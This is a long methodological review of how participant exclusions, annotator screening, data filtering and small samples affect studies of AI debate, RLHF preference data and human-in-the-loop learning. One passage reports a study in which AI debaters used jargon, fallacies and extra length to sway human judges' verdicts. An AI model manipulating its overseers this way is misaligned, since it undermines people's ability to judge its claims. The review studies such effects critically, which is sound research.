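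All 68 participants then judged claims with a consultant. According to an appendix, the researchers picked 51 of them for the debates using "performance metrics prioritizing thoughtful engagement and well-articulated reasoning". The main text mentions only the 68. The researchers made this selection after one condition and before the other, based partly on how well people had done the task.

The headline comparison therefore uses different sets of judges. Accuracy was 70.1% in 448 debate sessions with the 51 chosen judges, and 60.0% in 448 consultancy sessions with all 68. These counts match the averages of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies per judge. The same mismatch affects the results by belief group, where debate's advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptical ones.

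The selection is unlikely to explain all of debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy. If the 17 judges who did no debates completed an average number of consultancy sessions, they account for about 112 of the 448. If they were only guessing and got half of those right, the other 51 judges scored about 63% in consultancy, which reduces debate's advantage to 7 points. For the selection to explain the entire gap, the 17 judges must have been right only about 30% of the time on true-or-false claims, well below chance.

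The judges' first answers support the same conclusion. Before hearing from any AI system, they were right 63.2% of the time in the debate sessions and 61.4% in the consultancy sessions, so the chosen judges started only slightly ahead. After subtracting these starting scores, debate has an advantage of about 8 percentage points. This only partly corrects for the selection, because the researchers chose people for engagement and reasoning, which may matter more once a judge starts questioning the advisors.

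A better check would be to compare the debates with the same 51 people's consultancy sessions. This should require no new sessions, because Rahman and colleagues have released their data and their regression models already account for individual judges. The comparison still couldn't separate the benefit of debate from the effect of practice, since every debate judge had already done several consultancies. The researchers would have had to randomize the order to do that.

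Debate probably helped these judges more than consultancy did, since no plausible version of the selection removes the whole advantage, but the 10-point estimate is likely too high.

### A limit on reading speed

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller participant flow. Each participant read one debate between two AIs about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, fallacies or extra length. The tricks shifted verdicts toward the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

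People who twice failed a check on the instructions never reached the debate. Of the 400 who completed the study, the researchers excluded 29 for reading at 400 words per minute or more and two for failing a question about what happened in the story. That left 369 people, of whom 297 had read a manipulated debate and 72 an unmanipulated one. The plan called for 320 and 80, so the groups lost 7% and 10% respectively.

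Liu and colleagues disclose in a list of deviations that their speed limit of 400 words per minute was not in the preregistration. They took it from a review that gives 200 to 400 words per minute as typical for silent reading, so their reason for it was unconnected with their results. But they applied it after assignment, and it could affect the conditions differently because one of the tricks was to make the argument longer. The study's software let people move on at 600 words per minute, which meant after 61 seconds for the shortest debate and 83 for the longest. At 400 words per minute, these debates take about 92 and 125 seconds, so a person who spent 100 seconds reading would stay in the study after the shortest debate but be dropped after the longest.

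About 59% of the 297 people chose the manipulated side. In the worst case, where all 23 missing people would have chosen the other side, the share would fall to about 54%. The shift would then be about 4 points in the same direction, but no longer statistically significant. If the missing people had chosen at random, the share would be about 58%, almost the same as the published result. The exclusions would matter only if hasty readers were nearly immune to the tricks, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

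The selection of debates matters more than the selection of people. The researchers showed every manipulated debate to six AI models and generated a new version unless at least one model's verdict moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks that had already worked on at least one AI model. The result still shows that people are vulnerable, but a debater using untested tricks might have less success.

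### Dogs that learned too fast

Researchers can also remove individual attempts without dropping the participant. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) did this. Its conclusion turns out to be sound, although the classification gives reason to worry about it.

They asked each person to train three simulated dogs, using a slider for reward and punishment. A dog had to learn to walk home from any of four tiles in a row. It started on the tile next to its door, so the teacher first had to drive it away from home to teach it what to do on the other tiles. Training stopped after 40 steps if the dog hadn't learned. The dogs were Q-learners, programs that keep a running estimate of the value of each move. They differed mainly in their discount factor γ.

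Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 people and excluded 11 who didn't finish, 19 because of errors in the experiment and 12 who chose "do nothing" for at least 36 steps. The remaining 749 people had trained 2,247 dogs. The researchers then removed 203 dogs that had learned in fewer than 11 steps, their estimate of the minimum an optimal teacher needs. They argue that these successes reflected luck and a misunderstanding of the goal. For example, someone who punishes every move can finish in four steps if the dog is lucky.

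This rule depends directly on the outcome, and the researchers applied it after assigning people to a type of dog. They don't describe it as planned in advance. The cutoff is also questionable, because 11 steps is the optimal teacher's average over 1,000 simulated attempts. Some of those attempts must have been faster than average, and the same rule would have removed them.

The study concludes that people are worse than the optimal teacher, and this holds with or without the excluded dogs. Excluding every dog that took fewer than 11 steps guaranteed that the human average would be at least 11, but the actual average for successful dogs was about 22. Restoring the lucky dogs, which took between 4 and 10 steps each, would lower that average to between 18 and 20, still far above 11. It would also raise the overall success rate from about 35% to 41%, while the optimal teacher always succeeds.

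The exclusion could have distorted the study's main finding more, because that finding compares types of dog. People succeeded with about 49% of the dogs that ignored future rewards (γ = 0) and 23% of those that gave them a lot of weight (γ = 0.9). If most of the lucky dogs had been of one type, removing them could have changed which type had the higher success rate.

The published confidence intervals make it possible to check this, because their width depends on the number of dogs. For a success rate p with an interval of ±h,

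number of dogs ≈ p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / h)²

In one group, 57 people trained dogs with γ = 0 and had a success rate of 51.3%, plus or minus 7.9 points. The formula gives 154 dogs, but these people had trained 171, so about 17 are missing. The same calculation for every group gives 29 to 37 missing dogs for each of the six types, and almost exactly 203 in total. With the missing dogs restored, the success rate rises from 49% to 55% at γ = 0 and from 23% to 29% at γ = 0.9, and all six types stay in the same order. A bad answer to all three questions is therefore a reason to check a result, and in this case the result holds up.

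### Writers who changed nothing

Researchers can also check an exclusion by reporting the results under a looser filter. Gröner and Chiou (2026) did this in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* after losing more than half of their participants.

The researchers asked people to edit ten AI-written summaries for either children or busy managers. One version of the system learned nothing from the edits, another used earlier edits as examples, and a third kept a running list of the person's preferences. If a system learns someone's style, its later summaries should need less editing, so they measured how similar each summary was to its edited version. An unedited summary gets a perfect score.

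Of 76 recruits, 64 finished. Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 who took less than five minutes, which they considered too short to read the instructions and all ten summaries. They excluded another 16 who had made no changes to the first summary, which they took as a sign of not trying. That left 30 people in groups of 9, 13 and 8. The group with the running list lost the most people, possibly because its system took longer to load.

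The rule of dropping participants who left the first summary alone depends on the outcome and favors finding improvement. These participants start with a perfect score and can't improve on it, so removing them lowers the starting average and makes any later rise look larger. The rule is less of a threat to the comparison between the three systems, even though the researchers applied it after assignment. No system has learned anything when it writes its first summary, so all three should do equally well on it.

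Only the group with the running list improved significantly between the first summary and the last (t = 3.97, p = .003). The researchers distrust this result because everyone in that group seemed to be cutting sentences with little rewriting, and the slow system may have driven away the more committed people. A system that drives away its careful users would appear to be learning, because the users who remain make fewer changes.

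In the looser analysis, Gröner and Chiou restored the 16 people who had left the first summary alone. Scores rose in all three groups, and the group with the running list was still the only one to improve, but the evidence was weaker, with t falling to 2.24. The appendix gives the p-value as .002, but with 14 degrees of freedom it should be about .02.

This is a useful check on one of the two filters, but it still leaves out the 18 people who finished in under five minutes, and results for the 12 who never finished can't be recovered. Worst-case bounds don't help, because 46 of the 76 recruits are missing from the main analysis and the bounds on the overall average would cover about 60% of the scale. The researchers themselves say that the high exclusion rate threatens the experiment's validity. Results for all 64 people who finished would have shown whether the improvement also depends on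 the five-minute limit.

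## Choosing annotators and comparisons for preference data

Companies that train language models on human preferences select many of their annotators and comparisons before they have a reward model to test. They screen annotators, dismiss some of them later, and discard ties, hesitant choices and pairs of answers on which people disagree. These exclusions determine whose preferences the reward model learns and, often, whose preferences the developers use to test it. They usually don't make two groups less comparable, as excluding participants after assigning them to groups can.

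### Annotator screening from 2019 to 2022

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers left quality control to Scale AI, which supplied the annotators and discarded data from low-quality workers. The researchers note that they report only the labels they used, so the total amount of human labeling was somewhat higher. The annotators liked the resulting summaries, but the researchers thought them fairly poor.

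Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, responded with much closer supervision. New annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts in paid training, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers preferred and why. The researchers kept those who met minimum thresholds for speed and agreement with the researchers, and later fired the lowest performers. On one set of comparisons, excluding those where either person was indifferent, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the training data as a whole, annotators agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time.

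For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to train and evaluate InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers scored candidates on how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and on how well they wrote replies to delicate requests. They also asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitivities they could recognize. The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on both sensitive texts and better answers, and a writing score of 6 out of 7, but made the final choice subjectively.

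In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic deliberately did not screen crowdworkers for agreement with the researchers. They judged the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80% of the data mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, expecting that people who wrote well would also be good judges. They banned a few people for very poor work. When they later measured agreement between crowdworkers and researchers on about 320 comparisons, it was only about 63%.

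The lower figure is probably due in part to the lack of an agreement screen, but the tasks also differed. In the summary study alone, agreement ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the annotator and on how similar the two summaries were.

### Agreement as a selection criterion

According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), researchers typically keep only annotators who agree closely with experts, so high agreement is partly a result of this screening.

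Suppose 100 careful people apply for a job comparing answers. Sixty share the researchers' taste for detail and agree with them on 80% of pairs. The other 40 prefer short answers and agree on 55%. Average agreement is 70%. If the screening test is long enough to measure each person's agreement accurately, a cutoff of 75% keeps only the first 60. Average agreement then rises to 80%, although nobody has become more careful.

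The researchers then train a new model on these 60 people's choices, and it learns to write detailed answers. If the 60, who like detail, prefer the new model to the old one 75% of the time, and the other 40 applicants prefer it 45% of the time, its win rate among all 100 would be 63%. Researchers who ask only the 60 they hired will report 75%.

A short screening test also lets some people through by luck. If every applicant truly agrees with the researchers 70% of the time, about three in ten will reach 75% on a test of 40 pairs. Those who pass will tend to agree less often on later work (regression to the mean), so researchers should report agreement on that work, not on the entry test.

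Both OpenAI teams used annotators they had screened for agreement to produce the training data and to judge the finished models. Stiennon and colleagues report that people preferred their smaller feedback-trained model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on written examples. These people were annotators whom the researchers had chosen and trained to judge as they did. The annotators may have shared a preference for longer summaries, since the feedback-trained models had learned to write them. Adjusting for length lowered the preference for these models by about 5 percentage points, but annotators still preferred the larger one's summaries about 65% of the time.

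The researchers defined their goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". High agreement is the right target for that goal because it shows that the annotators can stand in for the researchers, but it is poor evidence that people in general agree about what makes a good summary.

### Disputed pairs and ties

Discarding disputed pairs from a test set can make a reward model look more accurate without changing the model. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of answers. Nearly everyone prefers the same answer in 700 of them. People are evenly split on the other 300, so the recorded preference depends on who labeled the pair, and no model can predict it more than half the time.

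| | Accuracy on the 700 clear pairs | Accuracy on all 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 85% | 74.5% |
| Reward model B | 80% | 71% |

Model A's accuracy rises by 10.5 points when its developers drop the disputed pairs. If they report accuracy on all the pairs and model B's developers report it only on the clear ones, model B appears to lead by 80% to 74.5%, even though it is the worse model.

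Agreement between annotators is a useful yardstick for a reward model's accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they had learned from 72.4% of the time. Those annotators agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so the models did about as well as another annotator would have.

Filtering a test set is reasonable when researchers use the set only to choose between models. Stiennon and colleagues picked their reward models using only confident labels, which they expected to match their own judgment 80% of the time. They tested every candidate on the same filtered set, and the filtering reduced noise in the comparison. But accuracy on such a set would overestimate accuracy on comparisons in general.

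Removing annotators can have the same effect as removing pairs. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examined models that predict each annotator's own answers and found larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with the others. The number of answers an annotator had given made no significant difference. A developer who drops the dissenting annotators will therefore tend to report a smaller average error for the same model.

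Researchers sometimes also drop ties and near-ties. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to mark answers of similar quality as tied, then dropped the ties when training the reward model. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the crowdworker had expressed only the weakest available preference. Dropping ties is practical because the usual formula for fitting a reward model covers only wins and losses. But people differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Dropping ties would therefore discard much more of some people's work than others'. The people who called more ties also tended to agree less with the consensus, so it would reduce the influence of people with unusual views.

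### How filtering raises agreement

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, document the effect of each filter unusually well. Three to five annotators scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three most similar scores for each pair. They removed the 10% of pairs where those scores still differed by more than two points, because they could not be confident which answer people preferred, and then the 22% whose average score rounded to zero.

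They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Large disagreements count much more than small ones:

κ ≈ 1 − (average squared difference between scores for the same pair) / (average squared difference between scores for different pairs)

Kappa was 0.489 for the raw scores, 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the third. The researchers conclude that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement. It is, but it would work almost as well on meaningless data. Suppose three annotators ignore the answers and choose among the six scores at random. Of the 216 possible combinations, 60 have scores within two points of each other and survive the filter. Among these, the average squared difference is 1.47 for the same pair and 8.6 for different pairs, so

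κ = 1 − 1.47 / 8.6 = 0.83

(If −1 and 1 count as one step apart, kappa is 0.76.) Even if five annotators scored at random, at least three would favor the same answer, and those three scores would be within two points of each other, so the filter would never remove a pair. We can therefore learn very little about the annotators from the filtered figure. The raw figure of 0.489 is much better evidence that they weren't guessing, because random scores would give a raw kappa of about zero.

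*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger successor that uses the same approach. The researchers collected judgments from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, with extra requirements for specialist work, such as a relevant degree for science questions. They again kept the three closest scores and excluded large disagreements, and they removed any pair for which someone had called both answers invalid. Kappa was 0.890 for the remaining 40,476 pairs, which the researchers attribute to strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering itself. Outside tests provide better evidence of the data's quality. The best reward models trained on it scored 82.4% and 73.7%, each about 10 points above the previous best.

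Other recent datasets use similar filters. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 38% of its samples, including 15% on which the annotators, a small group of PhD students, could not agree. It reports an agreement score of 0.701 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. If alpha was calculated after the removals, it partly reflects the filter and not just how well the annotators agreed. *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, had 9 to 19 people score each image and set an agreement threshold of 0.9.

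Supervisor review can also raise agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor had at least two people review every annotation. The reviewers may have corrected mistakes, pulled everyone towards one standard, or both.

### The case for filtering

The best argument for filtering is that it can produce a better model, not just a better score on filtered data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets of uneven quality. Human annotators checked a small part using search engines and other tools, and the researchers trained a reward model on the verified pairs. They then used this model and other AI judges to check the rest, and kept 26 million pairs.

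This filter is circular because it favors labels that a reward model already agrees with, but the researchers evaluated the results on seven outside benchmarks. In an experiment with an early version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on their first reward model, while adding filtered pairs improved it steadily. Adding back the discarded pairs with their labels reversed helped further. In the final models, this also raised scores on tests with objectively correct answers, so many of the discarded labels were probably mistakes rather than minority tastes.

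By contrast, Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their data generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to include than to omit, and leaving out annotators with poor agreement did not help. The two results are compatible because Stiennon and colleagues had already trained and screened their annotators, so there was less carelessness left to remove, whereas the public datasets contained many bad labels. The results suggest that a filter should be shown to help on data that it has not filtered.

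Developers can also detect careless annotators without checking whether they agree with others. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a dataset about online shoppers' intentions, excluded workers who repeatedly chose the same option, whatever the question. Someone with unusual but considered views would pass this check. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method to separate spam from systematic disagreement, and warns that older methods can make good annotators who disagree look like bad ones. The method works less well when only a few members of a minority group label an item. In simulations, accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as the share of spam rose from zero to 25%.

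Removing a few bad annotators won't remove all the inconsistency in ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. In PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since the prompts are not identical, but they are too common to come from only a few careless annotators.

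Much of the disagreement between annotators has causes other than carelessness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, traced most disagreements in the preference datasets they studied to causes such as vague requests and differing tastes in style. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts who rated AI answers about mental health disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, and averaging their scores doesn't settle which philosophy is right.

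A developer may still choose one standard. A company can reasonably want an assistant that follows its safety rules even if half the public would prefer looser ones, and it needs annotators who apply those rules. Wang and colleagues, for example, told annotators to consider whether code had enough comments. Their reward model trained only on coding data did poorly on outside coding tests, and they suspect this is because those tests measure only whether the code is correct.

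Choosing a standard is defensible as long as the developer describes the result accurately, as Ouyang and colleagues do. They write that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of their annotators, who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and to their own preferences, since they wrote the annotators' instructions. They don't claim that these are the right people to ask.

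### Tests with other annotators

Researchers can check how much a result depends on screening annotators by also asking people who weren't screened. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors. This group took no screening test and produced none of the training data, but preferred InstructGPT to the older model, GPT-3, about as often as the original annotators did. If InstructGPT's win rate had come mainly from the screening, the second group should have preferred it less often.

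The unscreened annotators agreed with each other more often than the screened annotators did, 77.3% of the time compared with 72.6%. One group may have had harder answers to compare, but these rates are no evidence that screening created the agreement among the screened annotators.

The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and it has limits. Both groups came from the same vendors, so the test can't show what other users would prefer. The gap between the models was also very large. The original annotators preferred the largest version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and differences in taste are more likely to matter when two models are close.

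In another test, the researchers divided their original annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose choices they had been trained on. Since guessing gives 50%, the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over chance with new annotators. But all five groups had passed the same screen, so the test doesn't show how well the models would predict the choices of people who would have failed it.

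Bai and colleagues' results suggest that screening annotators for agreement isn't always necessary. Their best reward model chose the better answer 86% of the time on a separate test the researchers helped write, even though individual crowdworkers often disagreed with the researchers. Training on many people's choices can average out much of the individual noise.

When a dataset keeps every annotator's ratings, other researchers can run such tests years later. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between six models. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons. On the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups' votes still ranked the six models in the same order.

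That stability depends on the small number of models. Switching from one group to the other typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points. Jha estimates that a shift of this size would change at least one position on a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time. Jha also tested three AI judges, and all agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. How well an AI judge "agrees with humans" therefore depends partly on which humans the researchers hired.

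The opposite winners are weaker evidence that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. Suppose all four annotators share one standard and each picks the better answer 80% of the time. When the two experts agree with each other and the two crowdworkers do too, the pairs will still name opposite winners 11% of the time by chance. A better test would regroup the same four people into two pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker. If these mixed pairs name opposite winners just as often, the 9.2% rate is noise.

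MultiPref allows this check because it includes the individual labels. Jha could not use two other well-known datasets, because PRISM has only one rater for each conversation and HelpSteer2 contains combined scores with no record of who gave them.

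## Small user studies

Annotation projects employ dozens or even thousands of people, but many studies of training and oversight have fewer than 20 participants. Even if the researchers report every participant's results, chance can strongly affect the overall result.

### Intervals for small counts

In the Deep TAMER bowling experiment, six of nine trainers produced agents that outscored them. The natural estimate of the success rate for trainers in general is 67%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 93%. At the lower end of that interval, six or more of nine trainers would succeed only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end, six or fewer would succeed equally rarely.

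| Count | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9 | 67% | 30% to 93% |
| 9 of 9 | 100% | 66% to 100% |
| 8 of 27 | 30% | 14% to 50% |
| 60 of 90 | 67% | 56% to 76% |

The bowling result therefore doesn't show whether the method fails for most trainers or works for nearly all of them. Even if all nine had succeeded, the method could still fail a third of the time. The third row is the later Tetris experiment, in which eight of 27 trainers produced agents that could barely play. The true failure rate could be anywhere from one in seven to one in two.

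These intervals account only for chance. They are calculated as if the trainers were a random sample of the people the claim is about, which university volunteers rarely are.

### Statistical power and exaggerated effects

The power of a study is the probability that it will find a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Suppose a laboratory compares two training methods with nine people each, and the new method is truly better by 0.8 standard deviations. Under the guidelines most researchers use, that is a large effect. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

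√(1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.47 standard deviations

With 16 degrees of freedom, a two-sided t-test at the 5% level requires a difference of at least 2.12 standard errors. The standard error here is 0.47 standard deviations, so the laboratory will detect the effect only if it observes a difference of about one standard deviation or more, which is larger than the true effect. That will happen about 36% of the time. To reach the usual target of 80% power, the laboratory would need 26 people per group.

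Whenever this study detects the effect, it overstates its size. The average significant result is about 1.4 standard deviations, or 1.7 times the true effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, and they find that it becomes a problem when power is below about 50%. They also define the Type S (sign) error rate, the probability that a significant result points in the wrong direction. If the true effect in the laboratory's study is only 0.2 standard deviations, power falls to 7%, significant results overstate the effect's size at least fivefold, and about 13% of them favor the worse method.

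This happens if researchers publish significant results more readily than other results or readers remember them better, even when nobody hides a run or drops a trainer.

A study with thousands of participants can still be too small if the effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter (p = .015). Other research on birth ratios finds differences of around one point. If the true difference were one point, significant results from this design would overstate it eightfold on average, and 19% would have the wrong sign.

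Calculating an exaggeration ratio requires a guess about the true effect. Gelman and Carlin say this guess should come from outside the study, since the study's own estimate may be inflated. They recommend doing the calculation both before and after data collection. But Gelman writes in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016) that he would not typically use these tools himself, because he doesn't want to summarize results by statistical significance. Lakens was surprised by this, he writes in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), because the original article recommends the tools so firmly.

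Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argue that other statistics are usually more useful than Type S and Type M errors. One is the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would be significant, which is one standard deviation for two groups of nine. It seems better for interpreting a small user study because it requires no guess about the true effect size. If a difference of one standard deviation is implausibly large for the method in question, readers should treat a significant result with suspicion.

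### Five people and 500 answers

Experiments on oversight often collect many answers from each of a few people. In the sandwiching experiment described earlier, five people each answered 100 exam questions alone. Their 500 answers are not independent observations, because a person who knows a lot of trivia will tend to do well on all 100 questions. A person's 100th answer therefore adds much less information about people in general than an answer from someone new.

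Let ρ be the correlation between two answers from the same person, which is also the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences between people. If P people each give m answers, the effective sample size is

P × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of answers, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 251 |
| 0.05 | 84 |
| 0.12 | 39 |
| 1 | 5 |

ρ can be roughly estimated from the published scores. On the exam questions, one person scored 84% and the other four averaged 57%. The researchers left out the top scorer, but an estimate of how much people differ should include that person. Even if the other four all had the same score, ρ would be about 0.05, and the 500 answers would carry as much information as about 84 independent answers. On the reading questions, where one person scored 89% and the others averaged 49%, ρ would be at least 0.12, and the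 500 answers would be equivalent to 39 or fewer independent ones. These estimates are shaky because they come from five people, but even a small correlation clearly matters when each person answers so many questions.

The standard error for average accuracy is 2.2 percentage points if the exam answers are treated as independent, but 5.4 points if it is calculated from the five people's scores. Asking each person more questions can't solve this problem, because the effective sample size never exceeds P/ρ, where P is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. With five people and a correlation of 0.05, the limit is equivalent to 100 independent answers.

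The experiment's main result is less vulnerable because each person answered questions both with and without the model's help. Someone who knows a lot of trivia has an advantage in both conditions, and that advantage cancels out when the researchers subtract one score from the other. The precision of the average gain then depends on how much the gain varies from person to person.

Questions vary too. If everyone answers the same 100 questions, an unusually easy set raises all the scores together. Researchers can allow for both kinds of variation with a mixed model, for example

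log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × help + uᵢ + vⱼ + wᵢ × help

Here "help" is 1 when the person has the AI's help and 0 otherwise, uᵢ is person i's general ability, vⱼ is how easy question j is, and wᵢ is how much more or less than average person i gains from help. The statistical model treats uᵢ, vⱼ and wᵢ as random draws from wider populations, so its estimate of b₁, the typical gain, applies to new people and new questions. Researchers who leave out wᵢ assume that everyone gains equally on the log-odds scale. If that is wrong, the interval for b₁ will be too narrow.

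For a simple average, the cost of having few people is easy to see. If everyone answers the same Q questions, then

variance of average = (variance between people)/P + (variance between questions)/Q + (remaining variance)/(P × Q)

Suppose the variance is 0.01 between people, 0.05 between questions and 0.19 for the residual, which are plausible values for right-or-wrong answers. With five people and 100 questions, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points. Doubling the number of questions lowers it to 4.9, and doubling the number of people lowers it to 4.1. A mixed model makes the uncertainty visible, but it can't estimate the variance between people well from only five of them, so the study still needs more people.

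### Large simulations with small human studies

Many researchers test a new method mainly with a simulated teacher, a program that gives feedback by looking up the task's true reward. They then add a small study with real people. The two parts test different things, and hundreds of simulated runs do not increase the number of people studied.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* introduces R4, a method that trains a reward function to rank clips of a robot in the same order as ratings such as "bad" or "good". The researchers tested R4 with simulated ratings on nine tasks, with five seeds each. On six of these tasks, they compared it with an older rating method, RbRL, and three methods that learn from preferences between pairs of clips. Eight people took part in the human study. Seven rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, and six rated clips of a one-legged hopping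 robot.

R4 beat RbRL in both tasks when trained with human ratings. The hopping robot earned an average of 1,410 points with R4 and 724 with RbRL (p = .0055), a difference of about two standard deviations. This is well above the critical effect size, which is about 1.3 with six values per method. The measured difference is likely somewhat exaggerated, but six people are enough to detect an effect this large most of the time.

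The statistics for the robot arm are harder to interpret because the published averages, standard deviations and t-value (3.88) fit a test on five values per method, although seven people took part. Each value could represent one person, or one seed averaged over all the raters. If the values represent seeds, the test provides little information about how much raters differ. For the hopping robot, the same calculation gives six values, which matches the number of people.

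The workload survey has a similar problem. Participants rated the difficulty of the task on several scales. The average for each scale is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests seven completed surveys. But the researchers introduced the survey only after the first three of the eight participants, so at most five people could have filled it in. Some probably filled it in twice, once for each task.

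The human study compared R4 only with RbRL, so it can't support a claim about all of R4's rivals. The paper's abstract combines human and simulated ratings in its statement that R4 matches or outperforms existing rating-based and preference-based methods. The evidence that R4 beats preference-based methods comes entirely from simulation, as does the evidence on walking robots. Seven of the eight participants in the human study worked or studied in computing, and all eight had degrees.

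Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, show the same pattern on a larger scale. Their method, SDP, starts by training a reward model to give random, aimless behavior the lowest reward. They added SDP to four existing algorithms and tested each on nine simulated tasks, for 36 comparisons. SDP significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of them and never significantly harmed either. Chance alone would produce only a few such successes. But the 36 comparisons aren't independent, because three of the algorithms extend the fourth, PEBBLE.

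In the human study, 16 people compared clips of a swinging pole. Seven did one task and 12 did a harder one, including three who did both. Muslimani and Taylor added the harder task partway through because the first turned out to be very simple. They disclose this and report both tasks, so the change conceals nothing. SDP significantly outperformed PEBBLE on at least one measure in each task. They call the design between-subjects, meaning that different people test each method, but everyone gave feedback to both methods. A test of the difference between the methods for each person would suit this design and probably be more sensitive.

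The study's weakest claim is that SDP works equally well for different kinds of people. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences by gender, age, education or background in computer science, and call this encouraging for use with the general public. But in the harder task, SDP's learning score averaged 6,248 for people with only a high school diploma and 11,045 for people with degrees. Only three of the 16 participants had no degree. If all three did this task, the difference between the two groups would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations to be significant.

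The p-value of .794 for that comparison makes the two groups look alike, but it appears to come from a one-sided test in the wrong direction. In the easier task, the averages by education are almost the same as the averages by computer science background, which suggests that the groups contained the same people. Yet the p-values are .742 and .258, which add up to 1, as they would if the researchers had tested the same difference in opposite directions. The study was probably too small to compare these groups.

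### How simulated teachers differ from people

The simplest simulated teacher always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. It never misunderstands the task or loses concentration, and researchers use the same reward to score the finished agent. *B-Pref* (2021) calls evaluation with only this ideal teacher unrealistic and offers several that behave more like people. One chooses more randomly when the two clips have similar rewards. Another is short-sighted and gives more weight to the end of a clip, and a third reverses its answer by mistake with a fixed probability.

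Experiments with simulated teachers can overstate how well agents learn from people. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that agents did worse with human annotators than with synthetic ones. The human annotators mislabeled 5% to 10% of comparisons. When the researchers added errors at these rates to the synthetic feedback, the agent's performance dropped little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, so human error explained part of the gap in that game. *MENTOR* (2024) reports that human and synthetic labels differed 10% to 20% of the time, yet agents learned at comparable rates from both.

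The kind of error matters at least as much as the amount. The R4 researchers prove that their method can recover the right order of clips from noisy ratings, provided that better clips still get higher ratings on average. Random slips meet this condition, so more ratings can compensate for them. But if people consistently overrate a robot that moves fast and then falls over, more ratings will only make the agent learn that mistaken preference more reliably. A simulated teacher that makes random mistakes doesn't test the effect of consistent errors like this one.

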